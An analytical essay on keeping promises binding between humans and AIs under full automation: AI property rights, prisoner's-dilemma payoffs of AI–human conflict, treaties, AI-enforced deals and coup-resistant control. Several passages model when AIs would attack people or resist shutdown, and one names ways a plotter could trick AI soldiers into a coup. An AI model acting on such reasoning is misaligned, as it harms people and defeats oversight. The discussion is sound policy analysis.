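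In *Trading for Peace* (2018), Jha writes that a vulnerable group whose services others need may also deter violence by threatening to leave, if it can move easily. A group that cannot move does better if outsiders find its work hard to monitor, because it can then hold back some of what it makes. Jha and Alberto Diaz-Cayeros found that indigenous communities in Mexico were more likely to survive the Spanish conquest if they produced cochineal, a dye that took delicate work and skill to make. They contrast the dye with gold and silver, which conquerors could take easily.

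Most property under full automation would be more like the gold. A solar farm cannot move, and its meters show exactly how much it produces.

### Property for the AIs

So far AI has been something that people own. AIs with aims of their own would be another group with different values, and people would have to decide whether to let them own things too. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that such AIs should have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue those who harm them, because these rights would give AIs a reason not to attack people. Their argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious.

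The law currently treats an AI as its maker's property. A company whose AI has the wrong aims can switch it off or retrain it, and the authorities would help if it resisted. An AI that expects this has a reason to strike first, which gives people a reason to strike even sooner. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with these payoffs:

| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
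| People leave AIs alone | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AIs would do little to deter them, because they already expect people to switch them off.

A right not to be switched off might solve the problem, but only with certain payoffs. In the top right cell, where people attack and the AIs do not resist, people could give the AIs 1,500 of their 5,000. The AIs would prefer this to the 1,000 they could get by fighting, and people would prefer the remaining 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, any grant big enough to satisfy the AIs would leave people with less than 3,000. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that AIs would trust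 such a grant, because everything it gave them would come at people's expense, so people would always be tempted to take it back.

Trade can benefit both sides. For example, people might supply computing power that AIs could use for their own purposes, in exchange for a cure for a cancer. A court can enforce a contract of that size, but it can't enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, because the victim of a breach would no longer exist to sue. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from many small deals to become far larger than anything either side could seize at the start. If trade added 3,000 to each side's payoff from peace, peace would be worth 6,000 to each, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack.

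Even then, a side that expected to be attacked would do better to attack, since it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. Each side therefore has to believe that the other expects peace. Salib and Goldstein think the law can help by giving everyone the same expectations. Property would also give AIs something to lose, so courts could fine them for fraud or violence. Companies already have these rights without a vote, and Salib and Goldstein think AIs could probably manage without one too.

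AIs that owned themselves would pay no profits to human shareholders. People would have to live on what they charged AIs for land, energy and computing power, or on taxes the AIs paid. Property rights for AIs would therefore leave less to share out among citizens.

### Would AIs uphold laws that benefit people?

A similar argument supports giving AIs a stake in human institutions as a whole. If people live on dividends and state payments, they depend on property and tax law. AIs with savings and contracts under the same law would lose them if it collapsed. The first such AIs would also need factories and power stations that people own, so AIs that kept to the law could grow faster than AIs that operated outside it. Most workers help pay for strangers' pensions because evading the tax or moving abroad would cost them more, and AIs might pay taxes for the same reason. They would have less reason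 to pay if the tax took nearly everything.

AIs could uphold the law in general while changing the parts that benefit people. British landowners, who once dominated Parliament, lost much of what property had given them even though property was never abolished. Cheap American grain cut into their rents from the 1870s, and by 1911 Parliament had introduced a new tax on large inheritances and removed the House of Lords' power to block taxes. The landowners remained comfortable, which would be a good outcome for people living among far more productive AIs.

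Owners can also respect each other's property while taking property from outsiders. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court held that private buyers could not get valid title to land from Native American nations. Settlers continued to enforce deeds among themselves as they took over the continent. AIs might similarly honour their contracts with one another and exclude people.

### When one side could take everything

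Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, meaning roughly human ability with a wide margin either way. People can switch off weaker AIs, while far stronger ones might need nothing from people and face no danger in attacking them. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep people useful to AIs for much longer than many expect. But under full automation, people would mostly have land and energy to trade, which a strong enough AI could seize.

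The stake an AI needs in order to prefer peace depends on its chance of winning a war. Suppose an AI with linear values owns 30 per cent of all resources, and a war would destroy a tenth of the total. It gains by attacking if its chance of winning is better than one in three. Doubling its stake to 60 per cent raises that threshold to two in three, but the extra resources would probably also make it stronger. An AI with a 95 per cent chance of winning would attack if it owned less than 85.5 per cent of everything, so people would have to give up most of what they had to keep the rest.

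The same arithmetic applies to a group of people with an unbeatable robot army. In both cases, small owners would be safer if there were many powerful owners and none could defeat all the others. Billions of AIs that owned themselves might not meet this condition, even if a register listed each one as a separate owner. Salib and Goldstein point out that millions of copies of one AI, all with the same goals, could act as a single decision-maker.

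## How could promises between groups be made to hold?

Small owners are safest when many powerful owners hold each other in check, but even then they rely on promises. A share, a vote or a border has value only if stronger groups honour it, and those groups may later have good reason not to. Lawyers, economists and engineers have proposed several ways to make such promises hold, ranging from long-established ones such as constitutions to ones that would need AI nobody has built yet.

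### Promises that nobody enforces

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under the one-page accord, each company is to monitor its most advanced models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee this work. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

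Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose an auditor it expected to be lenient. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Deadlines make a broken promise easier to notice. A company that broke its promise would lose some trust and might provoke lawmakers into making the same rules compulsory. These consequences could deter a company that hoped to gain a few months' lead on a competitor, but probably not one that could gain control of most of an automated economy.

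Some promises are hard to check. An executive order of June 2026 lets the federal government examine the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before their release, but only if the developers agree, as Newsday (2026) reported. The government kept the details confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken its promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the details.

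### Rights that a majority cannot vote away

A constitution can stop today's majority from taking away everyone else's rights. It puts some decisions beyond ordinary lawmaking and divides power, so several bodies must agree before any of them can do much harm. Goldstein and Salib give the US Bill of Rights and the Senate as examples.

Courts need someone else to carry out their rulings, though. In 1832 the US Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and in 1838 federal soldiers forced most of the Cherokee to move west of the Mississippi. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used troops to keep nine black students out of a school in Little Rock, despite a court order to admit them. President Eisenhower sent paratroopers to escort them in. In both cases, the outcome depended on how the president used federal troops.

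Elections are supposed to restrain presidents, but if AIs could vote, whoever made the most AIs might win. Goldstein and Salib suggest rules to prevent this, but each has weaknesses.

| Rule | What it is meant to prevent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the vote to AIs that only serve an owner | An owner voting many times over | Owners could train AIs to hold the owner's opinions as their own |
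| Cap the share of votes that AIs can cast | AIs outvoting people | AIs that vote together could still decide elections |
| Limit copying | Makers flooding the electorate | Makers could hide copies or run them abroad |
| Make copies differ at random in their political views | Makers gaining votes by copying | Whoever chose the range of views could favour one side |
| Give every new AI basic liberal values | AIs voting to abolish other people's rights | Groups may disagree about which values are basic |

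A cap on AIs' share of the votes would have to be low to make much difference. If AIs held 20 per cent of the votes and all backed one candidate in a two-way race, that candidate would need only 37.5 per cent of the human vote to win. Makers would still have a reason to produce copies, because whoever owned most of the AIs would control most of the 20 per cent. Random variation deals with this better, since a maker who paid for a thousand more voters could not know how they would vote.

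Goldstein and Salib expect all parties to prefer constitutional rules of this kind if buying votes is expensive, nobody knows who would win, and the contest could destroy what everyone shares. But a company that already owned most of the world's computers could probably predict the winner, so it would be easier to agree on the rules before any company was in that position.

Rules that are hard to change can also become outdated. Every American state has two senators and cannot lose its equal vote without its consent. In 1790 the largest state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest, and now it has nearly 70 times as many. A permanent cap on AI votes could become similarly disproportionate, and it might be unjust if AIs turned out to have wellbeing. Goldstein and Salib leave open which rules would be best, partly for that reason.

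### Treaties that both sides can check

Groups without a common government can make treaties, but each may suspect the others of cheating in secret. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, in 1972 and then built up a hidden weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, by contrast, American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's countries destroy nearly 2,700 missiles in total. Those inspections ended in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

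People who want to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans have proposed treaties of this kind. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says the treaty's stability would depend on each party being able to verify what the others were doing. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* proposes an international body that would monitor AI development and ban large training runs. Countries that broke the treaty could face sanctions or the destruction of their data centres. The speaker accepts that inspectors would struggle to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work.

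Under full automation, groups would also have to check for secret armies. Inspectors can count missiles, but a factory that makes farm robots might be able to make robot soldiers a week later. To find out whether it could, inspectors would have to examine the factory's software, which its owners would not want a rival to see.

AI might make such inspections more acceptable. The two sides could build an inspector together, let it examine a factory, allow it to answer only one question, such as whether the factory is making weapons, and then erase it, whereas a human inspector would remember what she had seen. But both sides would need to be sure that the inspector could not secretly send out other information, and it could not examine a factory whose existence had been kept secret.

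Inspections also have to be more reliable when cheating is more rewarding. If a group would gain 10 units by cheating undetected and lose 40 if caught, it would lose on average by cheating if inspectors caught more than 20 per cent of attempts. If a secret army would win it 1,000 units and the penalty stayed the same, inspectors would have to catch more than 96 per cent.

### AI built to carry out a bargain

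Two groups could instead build an AI whose goal is to carry out their agreement. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed descriptions of many kinds of values and build institutions that pursue them for millions or even trillions of years. Goldstein and Salib discuss one way this might happen, in which groups with different values negotiate a deal that gives each some of what it wants, and make the deal credible by giving AIs goals that reflect it.

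Such an AI could solve a commitment problem because a shift in power would not give it a reason to cheat. For example, two states might let a jointly built AI run the solar farms along their border and send 60 per cent of the electricity to one state and 40 per cent to the other. If the first state's army later doubled in size, the AI would still send 40 per cent to the second. It would also need to be able to stop the larger army from seizing the farms. In Finnveden and colleagues' scenario, most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution and give it the means to defend itself. States that struggle to trust each other might find it even harder to give an institution that much force.

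Each side would also need to know that the AI had the agreed goals. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro expects advanced AI to get around ordinary legal liability, but also to make possible "mathematically provable contracts", which would constrain AI systems by proof instead of the threat of a lawsuit. A proof could assure both states that the program follows the written agreement, but not that the agreement covers everything they care about. For example, if one state later built floating solar farms offshore, the AI might have no instructions for them.

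Goldstein and Salib doubt that groups would want a deal this strong. Liberal societies already have contracts, laws and elections, which bind people for different lengths of time and with different force. An AI could make a deal last far longer than any of these, but that helps only if the deal was good.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a case for settling some deals early all the same, because they benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. Suppose two states are racing to automate and have equal chances of winning. The winner will end up with 90 of the world's 100 units of resources and the loser with 10. If each state's value is the square root of what it holds, both would prefer to agree now that the winner will keep only 60. Each can then expect a value of about 7.0 on average, compared with 6.3 without the deal. Once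 the race is over, the winner has nothing to gain by agreeing to this. (States with linear values would be indifferent from the start, since they expect 50 units on average either way.)

Early deals can also lock in a serious wrong. When the American states drafted their constitution in 1787, they agreed that Congress could not ban the import of enslaved people before 1808, and that no amendment could change this before then. The bargain helped hold together groups with different views of slavery. Congress banned the trade from the first day the constitution allowed it. If machines had enforced a similar bargain with no end date, the trade might never have ended.

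An AI could let both sides amend a deal by mutual consent. They could then correct mistakes that hurt both sides, but this would not have helped enslaved people, who were not a party to the bargain. An end date would help more, but as it approached, the side growing stronger would have a reason to wait and demand better terms.

A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests that the United States and China jointly build one "consensus" AI devoted to "the good". The commenter argues that this would also solve the enforcement problem, because the two countries might need such an AI to enforce any other deal anyway. The commenter admits that the idea is far outside current politics. It also seems best suited to groups that would agree about what is good after enough thought, and groups with divergent values might never agree.

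### Bargaining at almost no cost

Some mutually beneficial deals never happen because negotiating them takes too much time. For example, a temple's drums might annoy 1,000 neighbours. Each neighbour would pay $3 a year for quiet, and the congregation would give up drumming for $2,000 a year, so a deal would leave everyone better off. But if negotiating took $2 worth of each neighbour's time, it would cost $2,000, twice the deal's net benefit of $1,000. If AI agents could negotiate for a cent each, the total cost would be about $10.

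The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach an efficient outcome whoever held the legal rights at the start. In "The Coasean Singularity?" (2025), Peyman Shahidi and colleagues consider how close AI agents could bring markets to that condition. Séb Krier has suggested that AIs acting for individuals could settle many kinds of disputes that people now put up with because negotiating is too much trouble.

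The temple would stop drumming in either case, but the legal rights would determine whether the neighbours had to pay. If the congregation had a right to drum, the neighbours would have to pay it at least $2,000 to stop. If the neighbours had a right to quiet, the congregation would have to offer them $3,000 to keep drumming, which is more than drumming is worth to it, so it would stop without being paid. But if the congregation had the right to drum and the neighbours had no money, it would go on drumming, however much they hated the noise. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that with bargaining this easy, what matters is largely "who starts with what". Under full automation, people without property would have very little to offer, even with extremely fast negotiators.

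Deals can fail even when negotiating takes no effort. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller don't know what something is worth to each other, no bargaining procedure can in general guarantee a sale whenever both would gain, unless an outsider subsidises it. A buyer who would pay $3 has a reason to claim that he would pay only $1. Better AI might help people discover each other's true limits, but it could also help them bluff.

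People would also have to trust their agents. A company that supplied both the temple's agent and the neighbours' could favour whichever paid it more, and a rich group might buy a much better negotiator than a poor group could. An agent must understand what its owner cares about, which is hard to describe fully to a machine or a person.

Easier bargaining also helps groups form alliances against weak ones. Two communities could agree in seconds instead of months to vote away a third community's share of a budget, and the third might find out only when its payments stopped.

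### Locks and threats

A group that could protect itself would not have to rely on other people's promises. In *The technology of liberalism*, Rudolf calls for engineers to build tools that help people control their own affairs. His best example is encryption, because encrypting a message takes almost no effort, while decrypting it without the key could take a supercomputer hundreds of years. He also recommends home batteries, 3D printers, AI whose supplier cannot spy on its users, and ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs.

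The lamps could also protect freedom. If they killed germs in buildings automatically and people could make vaccines quickly at home, governments would have less reason to watch everyone for signs of an engineered plague, and less of an excuse to do it.

Rudolf recognises that independence has a drawback. A household with its own solar panels is harder to coerce but has less reason to get on with its neighbours. He thinks trade has restrained coercion by making people depend on each other, and he does not claim to know how much independence is best.

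A reader of the essay objected that walls have never kept ordinary people safe. Encryption hides a secret only until someone stronger beats the password out of its owner. Walls can also protect cruelty, since a person could torment digital minds inside an encrypted computer without anyone else knowing. The reader argued that rulers treat people well when those people can hurt them, and that democracy came about partly because a peasant with a gun could kill a knight.

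Some history supports this. Rudolf cites research linking scarce bronze weapons with rule by a small military elite, and cheap iron ones with less centralised societies. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and in 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised in return to respect its borders. The promise did not stop Russia from seizing Crimea 20 years later, though keeping the weapons might not have protected Ukraine either, because Moscow had controlled the launch codes.

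However, being able to threaten others does not reliably lead to fair treatment. Another reader replied that a country full of guns may fall into civil war, as in Somalia or Afghanistan. The first reader expected AI weapons to overwhelmingly favour the strong and could not see how people would stay free after that. If that is right, ordinary people could lose their ability to threaten the strong just when promises mattered most. Defensive tools would still be worth having, since they make it harder to oppress people one at a time, but they could not protect a town from an army prepared to cut off its food.

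### AI that refuses to help seize power

Full automation would remove the soldiers and officials who might refuse to join a coup. *Liberty by Design* warns that it would also remove whistleblowers and employees who won't break the law. Developers could try to restore these checks by training AI systems to refuse.

Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of the values it wants them to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the constitution's most relevant passage, which compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, it should consider whether people are gaining power by fair means such as elections or by fraud and force, whether anyone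 can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

One of Claude's few absolute rules is never to help with the most extreme seizures of power, whatever the arguments. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic explains that fixed rules make an AI's behaviour easier to predict and test, though they can work badly in situations that nobody foresaw. Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse openly, as a "transparent conscientious objector", rather than pretend to help while secretly doing poor work. Open refusal makes Claude easier to trust, but a coup leader would also learn at once that he needed a different AI.

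OpenAI (2025) sets rules for its models in the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, the company promises not to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI warns that AI can concentrate state power, and argues that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use it. But if an elected government declares an emergency and postpones an election, any AI that refuses orders has to decide whether that government is still a democratic institution, and a mistake either way could be disastrous.

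AI soldiers would have some advantages over human ones in resisting a coup, because they have no families to threaten and cannot be bribed with property. But human soldiers each make up their own minds, whereas thousands of copies of one AI would probably all decide the same way. A plotter who found one convincing lie, or divided the coup into harmless-looking tasks, might get the whole army to take part at once.

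Whoever controls an AI might not need to persuade it to break a rule, because they can retrain it. A military might also insist on a version without the rule. Lawfare objects that a real constitution limits the ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, and that Anthropic's constitution for Claude does not set out to do this. Zvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early to make the constitution hard to amend, but notes that it does not settle who has to approve changes. Anthropic can tell Claude to disobey Anthropic, but it can also withdraw that instruction unless someone outside the company has a veto.

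Training does not yet make AI behave reliably. According to Baker Botts, a large number of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A rule that an army's AI must not help with coups would be more dependable if outsiders could test whether the AI follows it, if several companies supplied the AI, and if none of the models could be changed without the consent of people who would lose from a coup.

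### Who controls the enforcer?

Nearly all of these mechanisms need someone strong enough to make others comply, and anyone that strong is worth capturing. In 193 AD the Praetorian Guard, the force that protected Roman emperors, murdered the emperor Pertinax and auctioned the throne. A court with a robot army, or an AI that enforces a treaty between continents, would be much more valuable to capture.

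Rudolf describes this as a tension within liberalism. People need a central power to stop their neighbours from robbing them, but that power attracts everyone who wants to rule. He thinks good institutions make the choice between anarchy and tyranny less harsh. With elections, for instance, a government can be strong and the public can still dismiss it.

Dividing control among several people has a similar purpose. Suppose seven officials from rival groups each hold a key to an automated army, which moves only if enough of them turn their keys. Each official has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to join a coup, and a 50 per cent chance of being willing to use the army to defend an unpopular minority. If they decide independently, the number of keys required greatly affects how likely the army is to be used for either purpose.

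| Keys needed, out of seven | Chance that enough officials would join a coup | Chance that enough would defend the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 99% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 50% |
| 6 | Less than 0.001% | 6% |

Requiring more officials to use their keys before the army can act makes a coup less likely but also leaves the minority less protected. Giving the minority one of the keys would help it block an attack on itself, but it would still need other officials to agree before the army came to its aid. Different rules for different actions would help more. The army could need six keys to enter a city but only two to guard a village against a mob, though someone plotting a coup would then try to disguise it as a guarding operation.

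The table also holds only if officials decide independently. If one company built all the locks, or one group grew rich enough to bribe everyone, seven keys would offer little more protection than one. Someone would also need to watch the engineers who maintained the army. *Liberty by Design* proposes that legislatures and courts use their own AI to oversee an automated government, with people still in charge. It urges citizens to insist on such safeguards before governments automate, because afterwards they may lack the power to do so.
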